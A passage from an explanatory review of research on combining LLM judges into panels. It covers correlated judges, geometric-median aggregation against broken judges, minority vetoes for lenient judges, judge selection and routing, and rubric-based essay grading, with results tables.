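They also used a measure that doesn't treat every minority opinion as an error. If 60 percent of people call an item "entailment", 30 percent "neutral" and 10 percent "contradiction", the ideal panel splits its votes in the same way. On MNLI, the squared distance between the panel's split and people's averaged 0.197. A single human label drawn at random has an expected squared distance of about 0.454 from people's split. Averaging m such labels divides this by m, so the 32 judges matched people's split about as closely as 0.454/0.197, or 2.3, human labels would. The equivalent number of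 labels was about 3.8 on SNLI, 3.4 on AlphaNLI and, with a different panel of 32, 1.5 on a test of toxic comments.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the five or seven most accurate judges make the best small panel. They tried replacing one or two members with any of the judges left out. In all eight cases, the best replacement raised the accuracy of the majority vote, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. The added judges ranked between 11th and 32nd in accuracy.

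This fits the idea that several strong judges can be redundant, but the gains in accuracy are probably overstated because the search used the same 1,000 or so items to choose the best panel and to score it. In each test, it tried 3,645 panels of five and 6,475 panels of seven.

### Modelling the dependence between judges

If judges share mistakes, one remedy is to discount the agreement of those that tend to vote together, as Balasubramanian and colleagues do. In their most general model, the log-odds that the right answer is "yes" are

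b₀ + Σ aⱼJⱼ + Σ bⱼₖJⱼJₖ

where Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 if it votes "no", and the second sum covers every pair of judges. Each aⱼ is the weight of one judge's vote, and each bⱼₖ adjusts for both judges in a pair voting "yes". If the judges depend on each other equally strongly whichever answer is right, every bⱼₖ is 0. The rule is then an ordinary weighted vote, but with weights that allow for the dependence.

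They give an example in which the majority is probably wrong. Judges 1 and 3 share training data and prompts and usually vote alike, while Judge 2 usually votes differently. The correct answer is "yes" as often as it is "no". Suppose Judge 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes". This pattern occurs on about 0.48 percent of items whose answer is "no", but on only 0.02 percent of those whose answer is "yes". There is therefore a 96 percent chance that the answer is "no", despite the 2–1 vote for "yes".

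A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes the judges err independently gives "yes" a probability of 97 percent. It leaves out the dependence between Judges 2 and 3, which almost never both vote "yes" when "yes" is right.

The example proves that such reversals are possible, but it isn't typical. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right, and this pattern of votes would appear on only about one item in 400.

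Tests on real tasks are better evidence that the method is useful. The tasks were deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is correct. The method's gains were similar with six and ten judges. The table shows accuracy in percent with ten judges.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Model with dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
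| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.1 |

These gains suggest that Kohli was too pessimistic, at least on some tasks, in concluding that better ways of combining votes can't make up for correlated judges. The gains may come partly from information in the pattern of agreement. On the summary task, the estimated dependence between judges was almost four times as strong for good summaries as for bad ones. However, the main comparison covers only ways of combining votes, so it doesn't show whether the improved panel would beat its best judge.

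The method addresses judges that repeatedly make the same mistakes as each other. It can't recover the right answer when the panel is wrong but its votes look the same as they would if it were right. It also needs many unlabelled items, because ten judges form 45 pairs. The results above used between 1,000 and 3,000 items.

### Broken judges

Some failures affect only one or two judges. A model may refuse to grade an answer or return text that the program can't read, and some programs record this as a score of zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found that such failures affected an average of 0.6 percent of replies on one benchmark and 3.4 percent on another across 13 judges. The smallest judge failed on 33 percent of multilingual prompts.

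A simple average includes part of every such error. Suppose three judges score an answer for accuracy and clarity. Two give it (4, 3) and (4, 4), but the third fails and gives it (0, 0). The average is about (2.7, 2.3), far below both working judges' scores.

RoPoLL replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. In this example it is (4, 3). A distant score influences the geometric median no more than a nearby one, so a single broken judge can't move it far. When each judge gives only one score, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

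Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL by corrupting up to half of the scores. When they replaced scores with random top and bottom marks, RoPoLL had about 19 percent less error than averaging the scores. With 30 percent of scores corrupted this way, three small judges combined by RoPoLL beat Mistral Large 3, which has 18 times as many parameters as the three together.

The largest reported gains, of up to a thousandfold, come from simulated scores far outside the grading scale. Rejecting those scores would prevent most of the damage they cause, without a new formula for combining scores. When judges' errors were ordinary random noise, the simple average was the better choice.

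The geometric median works only if fewer than half of the judges fail on the same item. If three judges each failed independently on 10 percent of items, two or more would fail together on 2.8 percent. That figure would be higher if the judges tended to fail on the same items. The method also can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares, because it treats judges who agree as reliable.

### Judges that approve too readily

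*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied a mistake that nearly all judges make. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models, and the checking took an estimated 200 hours for five of those six.

Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid. Majority voting did not help much, rejecting only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback.

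Their first remedy was a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. The veto raised the share of invalid feedback rejected to 30.9 percent and still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback. The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. In the worst of the six cases, the estimate was off by 2.8 points with the veto and 4.8 with a majority vote. Before they repaired missing and badly formatted verdicts, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, but those verdicts had little effect on the veto.

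The veto is much better at estimating that share than at identifying bad feedback. Of every 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid. The veto would reject 23 of these and about 42 valid ones, so almost two-thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. In the estimated share, those mistakes partly offset the invalid feedback it accepts. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using the human labels, so another task might need a different one.

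Their second remedy uses human labels to estimate how often each judge accepts valid and invalid feedback. If a share g of a model's feedback is valid, a judge should accept a share equal to

g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

where v⁺ is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts and v⁻ is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 96 percent of valid feedback and 75 percent of invalid feedback, and approves 93.9 percent of a new model's feedback. Solving for g gives 90 percent.

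Small errors matter a lot with such a lenient judge. If the judge had approved 94.9 percent instead, the estimate would have been almost 95 percent. The method therefore fits all the judges and models together.

With no human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points. Human labels for one model's feedback made it about as accurate as the veto. With labels for five models, its average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. The veto's 2.8 points is its largest error across six models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

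The correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient toward every model's feedback, which would be false if the judge favoured models from its own family. It also estimates only a model's overall quality and doesn't show which pieces of feedback are bad. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges, so no veto could have rejected it.

### Choosing judges for each task

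A judge may be useful for only some kinds of items. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small set of labelled items to decide which judges to call. Their method greedily adds the judge that most reduces squared error on validation data, until no remaining judge helps enough to justify its cost. It then searches for specialists that help with a particular type of item, and calls them only for that type.

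They chose the best single judge on validation data too and scored everything on separate test items. This avoids the main weakness of Kohli's comparison. The next table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Best judge | All judges | Chosen judges | Judges called per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematical reasoning valid? | 62.5 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 2.9 |
| Is the code correct? | 97.7 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 1.7 |
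| Is the reply to a harmful request unsafe? | 83.5 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 2.3 |
| Which answer follows the instruction? | 68.2 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 3.5 |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 96.8 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| Which answer did users prefer? | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.6 | 1.0 |
| Is the solution correct? (MATH-500) | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.0 | 1.7 |

The panel of all judges beat the best judge on three tasks and lost on four. The chosen judges did at least as well as the best judge on every task except RewardBench, where they were 0.2 points behind. Most of the judges were small models, so the results might differ for a panel of leading models.

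On the safety task, the decision to call an extra judge depended on an existing safety classifier's verdict. A rule based on the human label would have been useless in practice, because new items don't have one.

More sophisticated ways of combining all the judges usually had a lower squared error than a selected subset, but cost two to seven times as much. On the safety task, selection used an average of 2.3 judges instead of all seven, which saved most of the cost and raised the error only from 0.107 to 0.109.

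The number of human labels limits how complicated a combination of judges can be. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), the same researchers compared simple weighted combinations with tables that learn a separate answer for every pattern of votes. The weighted combinations had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons. The tables did well on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a complicated interaction among six judges, once there were enough labels to cover the patterns.

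*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) chooses a jury for each item. It trains a program to predict each judge's reliability from features of the text, such as its length or how much shorter a summary is than the original article. In one task, the program chose a judge least often for the items on which that judge was weakest. This could help when a judge's mistakes are related to the features the program measures, but it can't help with other mistakes.

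### Essays and other open-ended answers

Kohli's tests all had a fixed set of possible answers, and judges might make less similar mistakes when grading longer work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of grading with rubrics, gives little reason to expect this. On all seven sets of items with graded scores, the judges agreed with each other more than with the gold labels. In a sample of 84 confident errors by a specialised grading model, the median verdict of three LLM judges repeated at least 82. Some of the labels may be wrong, but if they are right, adding the panel would have corrected almost none of these errors.

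Even expert graders can disagree about an essay's score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared LLM judges with three human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays. For one answer, on a point that the grading rules didn't settle, one examiner gave a 1 and the other two gave a 7 and an 8. Three of the LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6.

Choosing judges by their agreement with the examiners' average would favour the reading of the rules shared by the two more generous examiners. A judge that agreed with the stricter examiner would look inaccurate and be dropped, even if the stricter reading was reasonable. None of the models tested, including the stronger ones, graded as the stricter examiner did.
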